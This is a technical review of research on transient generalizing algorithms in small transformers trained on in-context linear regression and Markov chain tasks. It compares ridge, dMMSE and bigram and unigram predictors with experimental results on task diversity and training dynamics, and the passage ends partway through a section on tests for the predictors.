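# Transient generalizing algorithms in in-context regression and Markov chain tasks

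## The two toy tasks and the predictors that solve them

A transient generalizing algorithm is a prediction method that a neural network learns partway through training and later loses. While the network uses this method, it can handle problems that were absent from its training data. Afterwards, it relies on a method tied to the training problems. Researchers have studied the effect mainly in small transformers and on artificial data. Much of this research uses two tasks: fitting a linear function to a few noisy points, and predicting the next state of a random process called a Markov chain. The best possible predictor for each task has a known formula, so experimenters can check which formula the network's output resembles at any point in training.

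A transformer is the kind of network behind large language models. It turns each element of a sequence into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which compares the vector at one position with the vectors before it and pulls in information from those that match, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that transforms each vector separately. Each block adds its output to its input, and the network predicts the next element from the output of the last layer. Only attention can move information between positions, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy point out in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026).

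Pretraining sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside these blocks. Each training step takes a batch of sequences, measures the error in the network's predictions (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The weights stay fixed after pretraining, but the network can still use examples in its input to handle a task, which is called in-context learning. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually produce the French for the fourth.

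It is hard to tell whether a task is new to a language model, because nobody can list all the tasks in a large body of text. Artificial data remove that difficulty. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) named transience in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using a classification task that a network could solve either from examples in the input or from labels stored in its weights. The network first learned in context, then switched to the stored labels while the training loss kept falling.

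### The common design

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) describes experiments of this type as learning a finite mixture of tasks. Each task is a hidden rule that generates sequences. Before training, the experimenter draws M rules from a broad distribution and fixes the list. To make each training sequence, the computer picks a rule from the list at random and generates new data from it. The network receives the sequence without a label identifying the rule. M, called the task diversity, is the main variable the experimenter changes.

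Training uses new sequences at every step, so the network almost never sees the same one twice and gains nothing by storing them. Only the list of rules is finite, so "memorizing" has a narrower meaning in this literature than elsewhere in machine learning. It means encoding the M rules in the weights so that the network can recognize which one generated a sequence and apply it.

Experimenters test the network on fresh sequences from the M training tasks (in-distribution) and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same broad distribution (out-of-distribution). A network that uses only the context scores equally well on both tests. One that relies on a stored list of the training tasks does better on those tasks but usually worse on new ones.

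Each test has its own ideal predictor, and both predictors are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each task before any data arrive, and uses the context to update those probabilities. It then averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each task by its updated probability. The memorizing predictor's prior includes only the M training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the broad distribution from which the experimenter drew them.

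### Regression

In the regression task the hidden rule is a vector w of d numbers, and each sequence is a list of pairs generated by

$$y_j = w\cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j .$$

The inputs x have independent standard normal entries, and the noise ε is normal with mean zero and variance σ². Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) introduced the version with a finite list of vectors in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Earlier experiments had drawn a new w for every sequence, which leaves nothing to memorize. Raventós and colleagues drew their M vectors from a standard normal distribution, mostly in eight dimensions, and used sequences of sixteen pairs with noise variance 0.25. The hidden vector stays the same throughout a sequence, and the network predicts y at every position, with no earlier examples for the first and fifteen for the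 last. The loss is the squared error, averaged over positions.

Both ideal predictors follow from one fact about squared error. For a given context S and any guess f,

$$\mathbb E\big[(f-y)^2 \mid S\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y\mid S) + \big(f-\mathbb E[y\mid S]\big)^2 .$$

No guess can affect the variance term, so the best one is the mean of y given the context. The noise averages to zero, which makes that mean equal to ŵ·x, where ŵ is the average of w after updating on the examples. With k − 1 examples in hand, Bayes' rule gives

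$$\hat w = \frac{\int w\,p(w)\,L(w)\,dw}{\int p(w)\,L(w)\,dw}, \qquad L(w)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

Here p(w) is the prior, and the likelihood L(w) is large when w fits the examples well. The two predictors differ only in p(w).

Suppose first that the prior is the standard normal distribution. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the exponential of

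$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\lVert \mathbf y-Xw\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\Big),$$

where the rows of X are the example inputs and **y** collects the example outputs. This is again a normal distribution in w, so its mean sits at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero yields

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf y .$$

This is ridge regression, or ordinary least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimate toward zero. The pull weakens as the number of examples grows. Ridge regression does not use the M training vectors.

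Now let the prior put probability 1/M on each training vector and zero everywhere else. The integrals turn into sums:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}}=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(w_m)\,w_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(w_m)} .$$

This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It is a weighted average of the stored vectors, and the weights concentrate on the vector that fits the examples best.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, the training list holds two tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, and the new task has w = 0.4. The first example is x = 1, y = 0.4, with zero noise. In one dimension, ridge reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), which estimates w as 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32. For dMMSE, the stored task +1 has an error of 0.6 on this example and the task −1 has an error of 1.4. Their likelihoods are proportional to exp(−0.72) and exp(−3.92), which gives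 odds of about 24.5 to 1 in favour of +1 and a weighted average of 0.92 as the estimate of w.

After ten such examples, ridge gives 4 / 10.25 = 0.39, close to the true value. The odds in favour of +1 have grown to about e³² to 1, so dMMSE gives almost exactly 1. The table compares these numbers with those for a sequence from the stored task w = 1, again with zero noise and every x equal to 1.

| Examples seen | Ridge, new task (0.4) | dMMSE, new task (0.4) | Ridge, stored task (1) | dMMSE, stored task (1) |
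|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On the stored task, dMMSE is nearly perfect after one example, while ridge is still less accurate after ten. On the new task, dMMSE gets worse with more examples. With none, it predicts the average of the stored tasks, which is zero, and misses by 0.4. With ten, it misses by 0.6, because it puts more weight on one of the two stored tasks as examples are added, and neither matches the new task.

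### Markov chains

A Markov chain moves among a fixed set of C states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In the transition matrix T, the entry T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Over time, a typical chain settles into a stationary distribution π, which gives the share of time it spends in each state.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, built a task from such chains with the same structure as the regression experiments. They drew between 4 and 2,048 transition matrices over ten states, sampling each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible set of ten probabilities as equally likely. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of 512 states. Gibson and colleagues used the same design with sequences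 of up to 256 states. The network outputs a probability for each state instead of the single number it outputs in regression, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next state.

This task has four reference predictors, each combining one of two context statistics with one of two ways of using it. The statistic is either how often each state occurs (unigram) or how often each state follows each other state (bigram). Inference predictors turn these counts directly into a prediction, whereas retrieval predictors use them to identify a stored chain and then predict with that chain's transition matrix.

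Write the context as x₁, …, x_t, with current state i = x_t. Let n_j be the number of times state j occurs in it and n_ij the number of times j directly follows i. Unigram inference predicts the next state from its overall frequency and ignores the current state:

$$P(j)=\frac{n_j}{t}.$$

Bigram inference looks only at what followed earlier visits to the current state:

$$P(j)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{\sum_l n_{il}+C}.$$

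The flat Dirichlet prior adds one to each transition count, as if each transition had already been seen once. Without these added counts, any transition missing from the context would get probability zero. A two-layer transformer can do this computation with an induction head, an attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what came next.

Both retrieval predictors average the stored matrices,

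$$P(j)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\,T_m(i,j),$$

and differ in how they weight the chains. Unigram retrieval asks how well a chain's stationary distribution accounts for the states in the context, while bigram retrieval asks how well its transition matrix accounts for the moves between them:

$$q_m^{\text{uni}}\propto p_m\prod_{s=1}^{t}\pi_m(x_s),\qquad q_m^{\text{bi}}\propto p_m\prod_{s=2}^{t}T_m(x_{s-1},x_s).$$

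Here p_m is the probability of choosing chain m during training, which is 1/M when all chains are equally likely. Unigram retrieval ignores order when it identifies the chain, but it then predicts with the full transition matrix, so its prediction depends on the current state.

Gibson and colleagues derive all four predictors from a single Bayes formula by varying the prior (the stored chains or the Dirichlet distribution) and the likelihood (unigram or bigram). The next state in these chains depends only on the current one, so longer patterns add no information. Bigram inference is therefore the generalizing predictor for this task, and bigram retrieval is the memorizing predictor. The unigram versions are cruder, but they matter because networks temporarily behave like them during training.

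In the following two-state example, each of the four predictors gives a different probability that B comes next. The context is A B A B A, and the training list holds two equally likely chains. One switches state with probability 0.9 at every step, the other with probability 0.2.

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | B fills 2 of 5 positions | 0.40 |
| Bigram inference | B followed A both times: (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) | 0.75 |
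| Unigram retrieval | chains tied: (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.55 |
| Bigram retrieval | odds of about 410 to 1 for the fast-switching chain | 0.90 |

Unigram retrieval cannot choose between the chains, since both spend half their time in each state, and so it splits the difference. Bigram retrieval has four switches in a row to work with, whose likelihood is 0.9⁴ under one chain and 0.2⁴ under the other. That all but settles the matter. (Gibson and colleagues also add one count per state in unigram inference, which would change 0.40 to 0.43.)

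Bigram retrieval's high confidence is justified if the sequence came from one of the stored chains. If it came from a new chain that switches half the time, bigram inference would approach the correct switch probability of 0.5 as the context grew. Bigram retrieval would settle on the slow chain, which is the better fit of the stored chains, and would predict a switch with probability 0.2 however long the context. Park and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the number of states grows. With ten states, the unweighted average of all the stored chains typically predicts a newly drawn chain better than the nearest stored chain does. More context therefore makes retrieval less accurate on new chains, because retrieval settles more firmly on a single stored chain.

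### Why memorizing wins on the training loss

The training loss measures performance on the M listed tasks. The memorizing predictor is by construction Bayes-optimal for those tasks, so no other predictor can have a lower expected loss on them. Averaging the identity for squared error over training contexts also gives the excess loss of any other predictor. The variance term is the same for every predictor, so the excess is the mean squared difference between that predictor's predictions and those of dMMSE. For ridge, this excess is above zero for every finite M because the two formulas never coincide on all contexts. The same argument holds under cross-entropy, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) in place of the squared difference.

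The penalty is largest for short contexts. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that ridge and dMMSE both converge on the true vector as examples accumulate, provided it is on the training list. Their predictions differ most at the start of a sequence, especially while there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the data alone cannot determine w and the predictions also depend on the prior. In the worked example, ridge's shortfall on the stored task drops from 0.20 after one example to 0.02 after ten.

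For Markov chains the advantage lasts longer, because picking a chain from a list takes far less evidence than estimating one from scratch. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, while choosing among 128 stored chains takes only seven bits of information. Gibson and colleagues computed that, for a list of that size, bigram retrieval comes near its best performance with about 100 states of context, while bigram inference needs around 10,000 to match it. A network that trains on sequences of a few hundred states can therefore always lower its loss by storing the chains, as long as it has the capacity.

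The penalty shrinks as M grows. The dMMSE formula averages over M random draws from the normal distribution, and the ridge formula takes the same average over the whole distribution. By the law of large numbers, the first approaches the second; Carroll and colleagues state the convergence for any fixed context. In the one-dimensional example, if the list held ten thousand values spread along the line instead of just +1 and −1, many of them would lie near 0.4, and the weighted average after one example would be very close to ridge's 0.32. With a long enough list, dMMSE is barely more accurate than ridge, which ignores the stored tasks.

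The list must be longer in higher dimensions because the stored vectors have to cover the space of plausible tasks, and the volume of that space grows exponentially with d. With about a million stored tasks, Raventós and colleagues found that dMMSE's predictions on new tasks moved steadily further from ridge's as they raised the dimension from 8 to 32. Markov chains with ten states occupy a much larger space still, and in Gibson and colleagues' calculations the losses of bigram retrieval and bigram inference stayed roughly level over a broad range of M. The training loss of unigram retrieval rose with M and eventually exceeded that of bigram inference, because state frequencies distinguish a few chains well but many chains badly. So for a network that has not yet learned to use bigrams for retrieval, the number of chains determines whether unigram retrieval or bigram inference gives the lower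 training loss.

### The two puzzles

Every training sequence comes from the list of tasks, so the predictor that minimizes the loss is the one that memorizes the list. One would expect a network to move toward this predictor and do badly on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalization under these conditions "rather paradoxical". They point out that the same difficulty arises for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model that fully optimized its training objective could only reproduce its training images, so a model that generates new images must have fallen short of the optimum.

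Transformers nonetheless learn to handle new tasks. At intermediate values of M, they come to resemble ridge or bigram inference at some point in training, and their out-of-distribution loss drops accordingly. The first puzzle is why they learn the general method at all when a method with lower training loss exists. Limited capacity alone does not explain this. A network too small to store the whole list could underfit the training data in many ways, and Wurgaft and colleagues ask why it arrives at the solution that matches the process from which the tasks were drawn.

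The second puzzle is why the network then stops using the general method. Its out-of-distribution loss rises again while its training loss keeps falling, a pattern that Carroll and colleagues named "transient ridge" in the regression task. This order is the reverse of the better-known grokking, in which transformers that learn modular arithmetic first memorize their training examples and only later learn a rule that covers the rest.

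An easy explanation for the general method's appearance makes its later loss harder to explain, and vice versa. If training favours whatever predicts the training data best, the loss needs no special explanation, but the appearance does. Some researchers have suggested that networks are biased toward simple solutions, and ridge is simpler than a formula that carries M stored vectors. That would explain why the general method appears but, as Carroll and colleagues object, not why the network later replaces it with a complicated one.

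## What transformers do in the regression task

Whether a trained transformer ends up close to dMMSE or close to ridge depends mainly on M, the number of regression vectors on its training list. Raventós and colleagues showed this by training the same network design on lists of up to 2²⁰ vectors (about a million) and comparing the finished networks. In later experiments that also tested networks throughout training, many of those that finished near dMMSE had come close to ridge earlier in training.

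### How behaviour changes with the number of tasks

The main network in these experiments had eight layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Each run took 500,000 steps with 256 new sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total. This total was fixed, so a longer list of tasks meant fewer sequences per task: two million with 64 tasks, about 3,900 with 2¹⁵ tasks and about 120 with 2²⁰.

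Raventós and colleagues measured each network's loss on training tasks and on new ones. They also compared its predictions directly with those of the two ideal predictors. The distance to ridge is

$$\Delta_{\text{ridge}}=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k)-\hat y_k^{\text{ridge}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where f(S_k) is the network's k-th prediction in a sequence, K = 16 is the number of predictions and D = 8 is the dimension. The distance to dMMSE has the same form. On training tasks, the distance to dMMSE equals the network's excess training loss divided by D.

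With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's loss closely followed that of dMMSE. It was nearly optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. As the number of training tasks, M, increased, the network's loss moved smoothly toward ridge's on both training and new tasks. The loss of dMMSE also approaches ridge's, but much more slowly. Over a wide range of M, the network therefore did far better on new tasks than dMMSE, which minimizes the training loss, but the network's training loss stayed above that minimum.

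Although the change is smooth, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold by varying the amount of data per task. They raised the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, keeping the list and the number of steps the same. When M was below a value between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), more data brought the network closer to dMMSE, as one would expect. When M was above that value, more data brought the network closer to ridge, on both training tasks and new tasks.

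That value is the task-diversity threshold. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Runs of 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps, with batch sizes chosen to keep the total number of sequences equal, also produced networks that behaved identically at every M. The number of sequences per task therefore seems to drive the result, at least within this range.

### Why the crossing looked like a phase transition

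Curves of distance to ridge against M, one for each amount of data, cross at the threshold. Below the threshold, networks with more data are farther from ridge, and above it they are closer. The change from one behaviour to the other therefore gets steeper as the data increase.

Physicists look for the same pattern when they locate phase transitions in computer simulations. As the temperature rises, a small magnet loses its magnetization gradually and a larger one loses it more abruptly. With a suitable measure of magnetization, the curves for different sizes cross near the temperature at which an infinitely large magnet would change state all at once. In the regression experiments, the number of sequences per task corresponds to the magnet's size. Raventós and colleagues concluded that with unlimited sequences per task the network would jump from dMMSE to ridge at the threshold. They inferred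 this from a fourfold increase in data, and the inference holds only if the crossing point does not move as the data grow further.

They also looked for signs of the transition in the networks' weights. Here they used a smaller network with four layers, whose threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They paired a network trained on a finite list with one that had received a new task in every sequence, both starting from the same initial weights. They then averaged the two sets of weights and compared the training loss of the averaged network with the mean loss of the original two:

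$$\text{barrier}=L\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)-\frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2}.$$

The loss barrier between the two networks was small when the list had about 2¹³ tasks or more, and large when it was shorter. A small barrier suggests that the network trained on the list ended up in the same valley of the loss surface as the network that had no list to memorize.

### Tasks between the training tasks

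An average over random new tasks does not show how performance changes with distance from the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore tested the networks along paths between pairs of training vectors:

$$w_\alpha=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert+\lVert w_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j}{\lVert \alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j\rVert},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

At α = 0 and α = 1, the task is one from the training list. In between, its direction turns from one training vector to the other. The first factor keeps the task vector's length at the average of the two endpoints' lengths, because a plain average of two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions would be close to zero. In eight dimensions, two typical training vectors each have a length of about 2.8 and are roughly perpendicular, so the midpoint of the path is about 2.2 from each.

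With 2⁵ training tasks, the network's error matched dMMSE's along the whole path and was well above ridge's in the middle. With 2¹⁰ tasks, its error in the middle was lower than dMMSE's but still higher than ridge's. With 2¹⁵ tasks, just above the threshold, the network did as well as ridge even at the midpoint. dMMSE performed poorly at the midpoints for all three task counts.

Blurred memory of the training tasks, at least as Raventós and colleagues modelled it, is not enough to explain the network's performance on new tasks. A network that could not tell thousands of training vectors apart might predict like dMMSE with a blurred list, and so do well on new tasks that lie between them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each vector in the dMMSE prior with a small normal distribution centred on it, using the width that worked best on new tasks. From 2¹³ training tasks upward,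 the network still had a lower error on new tasks than this smoothed predictor.

The threshold also fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ when the researchers drew the entries of the training vectors from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

### Networks that approach ridge and then leave it

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, repeated the regression experiment with the same network design, noise level and training length, and plotted the loss on new tasks throughout training. They had seen this loss fall and then rise in several harder problems, and chose the regression task for closer study because the effect was cleanest there. In one of the harder problems, each training family contained functions built from ten of the 55 possible products of two inputs, and the test functions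 used combinations of products not used in training.

They trained one network for each power of two from M = 2 to M = 2²⁰. The results fell into four groups:

| Number of tasks | Loss on new tasks during training | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | never improves | dMMSE |
| 16 to 64 | falls part of the way to ridge's, then rises | dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | falls to ridge's, then rises | between dMMSE and ridge |
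| 4,096 to 2²⁰ | falls to ridge's and stays there | ridge |

Panwar and colleagues call the rise "forgetting". Their paper is inconsistent about the networks with 16 to 64 tasks. The main text lists them as showing no forgetting, but the appendix, which describes their loss curves in more detail, says they lose whatever generalization they had gained. The table follows the appendix.

For networks trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks, when the loss on new tasks was lowest, it equalled the loss on training tasks. The network's list of training tasks therefore gave it no measurable advantage at that point, since using the list would have lowered its loss on those tasks. Averaging over all positions in the sequence can hide differences that cancel out, so Panwar and colleagues also checked each context length separately for the network trained on 256 tasks. At the low point, its loss on new tasks matched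 ridge's at every length. By the end of training, its loss on new tasks was between those of the two ideal predictors.

The effect does not seem to depend on one training setup. Panwar and colleagues found it at several learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight adjustment), with and without a schedule that changes the rate during training, and in networks of different sizes, although the amount of forgetting varied.

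Raventós and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall in their four-layer network. Below the network's threshold, the distance to ridge fell to a minimum and then grew again. The minimum came later when the list was longer.

This time course could also explain why the curves cross. A network that has not yet reached its closest point to ridge will move toward ridge with more training, even if it would later move away. If longer lists delay the closest approach, the curves for any two training lengths will cross somewhere, whether or not ridge is permanent above some value of M. The crossing therefore does not by itself establish a lasting change. To argue that there is one, Raventós and colleagues relied on longer runs of the small network, in which the threshold did not move.

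### Transient ridge in a two-layer network

Carroll and colleagues studied the rise and fall in more detail, using a network with two layers, four attention heads per layer, vectors of 512 numbers and 2.65 million weights. They trained 24 copies from the same starting weights for 150,000 steps each, with 1,024 sequences per step. The values of M ranged from 1 to 2¹⁵, and they trained one further network on a new task in every sequence.

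They also nested the training lists by drawing one long series of vectors and giving each network the first M, so the list of 16 tasks contained the list of 8. The first vector, which they call the root task, was therefore on every list, and they could compare all the networks on a task each had seen in training.

Networks trained on up to 128 tasks finished near dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more finished near ridge. The two networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two predictors. Their training loss was still falling slowly when the runs stopped, so they might have ended up elsewhere with longer training.

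For every number of training tasks M from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. The loss dipped only slightly with 6 and 8 tasks, and with 182 and 256 it fell and then rose only part of the way back. The low point came early, at about step 2,600 for 16 tasks and step 14,700 for 128. The learning rate was still rising at the low point in all these runs, since it peaked at step 50,000.

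### Following the paths through training

Loss on new tasks cannot show how a network handles the tasks on its list, so Carroll and colleagues compared the networks' predictions on the root task during training. They used a form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. This form, joint trajectory principal component analysis, treats each saved copy of a network as one point and analyses all the networks together.

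Carroll and colleagues first fixed 512 sequences from the root task. A network makes 16 predictions on each sequence, or 8,192 in total, and these predictions, in a fixed order, form one row of a matrix F. The row records what the network computes at one moment in training, whatever its weights look like. With each of the 24 networks saved at 2,203 moments, F has 52,872 rows.

Next they subtracted the mean of each column and decomposed the matrix as

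$$F=U\Lambda V^\top .$$

The columns of V are the principal components. Each is a direction in the space of 8,192 predictions, and they come in order of how much of the variation they account for. If V₂ contains the first two columns and f_M(t) is the centred row for the network with M tasks at step t, then

$$\gamma_M(t)=f_M(t)\,V_2$$

gives two coordinates for that network at that step. Joining the points in order of time draws its path on a flat map. Ridge and each version of dMMSE also make 8,192 predictions on the same sequences, so each has its own point on the map. Carroll and colleagues added these points only after computing the components, which means that the ideal predictors had no influence on the choice of directions.

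The first component mostly tracks progress in training and correlates strongly with the loss on the root task. The second tracks the difference between dMMSE and ridge, and its turning points coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks. This second component depends most on the third to fifth predictions in each sequence, where ridge and dMMSE still differ widely.

On the map, networks trained on very few tasks move directly to their dMMSE points. As M grows, the paths bend further toward ridge before turning back toward dMMSE. From 362 tasks upward, they go directly to ridge and stay there. Every row comes from the root task, so the bend shows that the networks predict roughly as ridge would, even on a familiar task, before they begin to use the list of training tasks. Carroll and colleagues attribute the bend to a changing balance between accuracy and complexity, and try to measure the two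 separately.

The map's two components account for only 27.5% of the variance in the predictions, so two points that are close together on the map may be far apart in the full space. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured the distance from each network to both ideal predictors without projecting onto the map.

The shape of the paths needs care as well, because principal component analysis can produce bends from data that contain no meaningful turn. For a random walk in many dimensions, the first two coordinates over a run of length T are approximately proportional to

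$$\cos(\pi t/T)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(2\pi t/T).$$

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting cos 2θ against cos θ gives a parabola, so the path swings out and comes back even though the walk was not heading toward anything. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the turn toward ridge as real only because the loss on new tasks, computed without principal components, turns at the same time. The shape of the paths also depends on which checkpoints are used. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training, and the paths looked quite different with only the evenly spaced ones.

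The map is good evidence about the order of events when read together with the loss curves and the direct distances, though it would be weak evidence alone.

### Why the thresholds differ

Raventós and colleagues put the threshold above 16,384 tasks, whereas in the experiments of Carroll and colleagues 362 tasks were enough for a network to finish near ridge. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Raventós and colleagues | Panwar and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
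|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Vector size | 128 | 128 | 512 |
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Steps | 500,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Sequences per step | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Total sequences | 128 million | 128 million | 154 million |
| Sign of being above the threshold | more data brings the network closer to ridge | network finishes near ridge | network finishes near ridge |
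| Where the change occurs | between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks | between 2,048 and 4,096 | between 256 and 362 |

Part of the gap comes from the definition. Panwar and colleagues used the same design as Raventós and colleagues, and their networks already matched ridge regression at 4,096 tasks. With the same number of tasks, Raventós and colleagues found that training on more data moved the network away from ridge. The two results are compatible, because a network can be close to ridge at the end of one run and farther from it at the end of a longer one.

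The definition does not explain the whole gap. Even when the networks are compared at the end of training, the change in the eight-layer design comes at a list about 6 to 16 times as long as in the two-layer design. The two designs use a similar total number of sequences, so the amount of data probably isn't the cause, but they differ in the number of weight updates and the learning-rate schedule. Raventós and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero over the second half of each run, while Carroll and colleagues held theirs at its maximum after step 50,000.

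Halving the noise variance doubles the factor that multiplies the squared errors in the likelihood L(w), so dMMSE settles on a stored vector after fewer examples. It also halves ridge's penalty. The gap between the two predictors is therefore different in the two set-ups, even for the same list of tasks. Depth, width, noise and schedule all differ between the set-ups, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the published runs. Turnbull and Simon question the emphasis on M and argue that the important factor is how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution.

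Wurgaft and colleagues later varied M and the number of training steps together, in regression and in two other tasks. For each combination they computed a score from the distances d between the network h and the two ideal predictors:

$$\text{score}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,\text{ridge})-d(h,\text{dMMSE})}{d(\text{ridge},\text{dMMSE})}\right).$$

A network identical to ridge scores 0 and one identical to dMMSE scores 1. A network that resembles neither can also get an intermediate score, so they reported the separate distances too. Plotted against M and training steps, the scores formed two regions with a clear boundary. At a fixed number of steps, raising M moved the networks from the dMMSE region into the ridge region. At intermediate values of M, further training moved them from the ridge region into the dMMSE region. Over the range they covered, the number of tasks needed to finish near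 ridge therefore depended on training time.

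## What transformers do in the Markov chain task

Networks trained on Markov chains also learn methods they later drop. Some of these changes occur even when there is no list of chains to memorize, so memorizing does not cause them.

### Training on a new chain every time

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence. The network therefore has unlimited data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, and no fixed set of chains to memorize. This makes bigram inference the best predictor for both training sequences and new ones.

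Most of the chains had two or three states, and each sequence was 100 states long. The network had only two attention layers, no MLPs and vectors of 16 numbers. Throughout training, Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions with unigram inference, bigram inference and a uniform guess, which gives every state the same probability.

The network started near the uniform guess. Its loss soon fell to the level of unigram inference, barely improved for a long time, and then dropped abruptly to nearly the level of bigram inference. At the second drop, the network's predictions moved away from unigram inference and toward bigram inference. Ten networks with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the drops came at different times.

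Bigram inference requires an induction head, which needs two layers. The first layer copies each state into the position after it. The second layer finds the positions where the copied state matches the current state and averages the states that occur there. One-layer networks never did better than unigram inference, even with eight times as much training. In the two-layer networks, the attention patterns at the end of training matched these two steps.

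Training goes through more stages on harder data. When the next state depended on the previous two, a larger network moved from a uniform guess to unigram statistics, then to bigram statistics, and finally to trigram statistics.

To find out why unigrams come first, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified network that gives each possible next state j the score

$$\sum_{s\le t}\mathbf 1[x_s=j]\sum_{r\le s} v_{s-r}\,W(x_t,x_r).$$

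The number v_d sets how strongly the first layer attends to the position d steps back, and the matrix W sets how strongly the second layer responds to each pair of states. The score is the unigram count n_j if v₀ = 1, all other v_d are 0 and every entry of W is 1. It is the bigram count n_ij if v₁ = 1, all other v_d are 0 and W is the identity matrix.

When training starts with all entries of v equal and all entries of W equal, the first step on two-state chains raises the diagonal of W about four times as much as the rest, which is a move toward bigram inference. It also raises v₀ more than any other entry of v, which is a move toward unigram inference. The entry v₁ becomes the largest entry of v only in the second step, once W has begun to favour matching states. So the first layer gets a useful signal only after the second layer is partly learned.

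The calculation also predicts that, for a while, the first layer should favour attending to tokens any odd number of positions back, although only a distance of one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop. However, the simplified network spends little or no time at the unigram stage, so it explains the order of the stages better than the length of the plateau.

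The unigram stage seems to delay the learning of bigram inference rather than help it. In a further experiment with two-state chains, Edelman and colleagues varied how much the state frequencies help predict the next state. At one extreme, the next state hardly depends on the current one, so the frequencies are nearly all a predictor needs. At the other, both states are about equally common in every chain, so the frequencies are almost useless. Networks trained near the second extreme learned bigram inference much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on sequences from the original distribution.

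In these experiments, the network first learns a simple method, then replaces it with one that is more accurate on both training chains and new chains. A network can therefore switch methods just because the better one takes longer to learn. Testing whether it also replaces a general method with one that relies on memorizing the training chains requires training on a fixed set of chains.

### Two tests for four predictors

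With a fixed list of chains, a network could use any of the four reference predictors, and Park and colleagues devised two tests to tell them apart. Their network used vectors of 64 numbers and trained for about 108,000 steps with 128 sequences per step. Some chains came up more often than others, but this had little effect on the results.

A single prediction reveals only one row of the transition matrix that the network is using, the row for the current state. Park and colleagues therefore generated ten contexts from each test chain, each 400 states long and ending in a different state. The ten predictions together form a complete matrix T̂. Its error, compared with the true matrix T\*, is

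$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat T\,\Vert\,T^*)=\sum_i \pi^*_i\sum_j \hat T(i,j)\log\frac{\hat T(i,j)}{T^*(i,j)},$$

where π\* is the chain's stationary distribution, so errors in common states count for more.

The first test measures whether the network uses bigrams. Shuffling the context leaves the frequency of each state unchanged but destroys the information about which state follows which. The score is

$$\text{bigram use}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat T_{\text{shuffled}}\Vert T^*)-\mathrm{KL}(\hat T\Vert T^*)}{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^*\Vert T^*)},$$

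averaged over test chains and limited to the range from 0 to 1. Every row of the matrix Π\* is the stationary distribution π\*.

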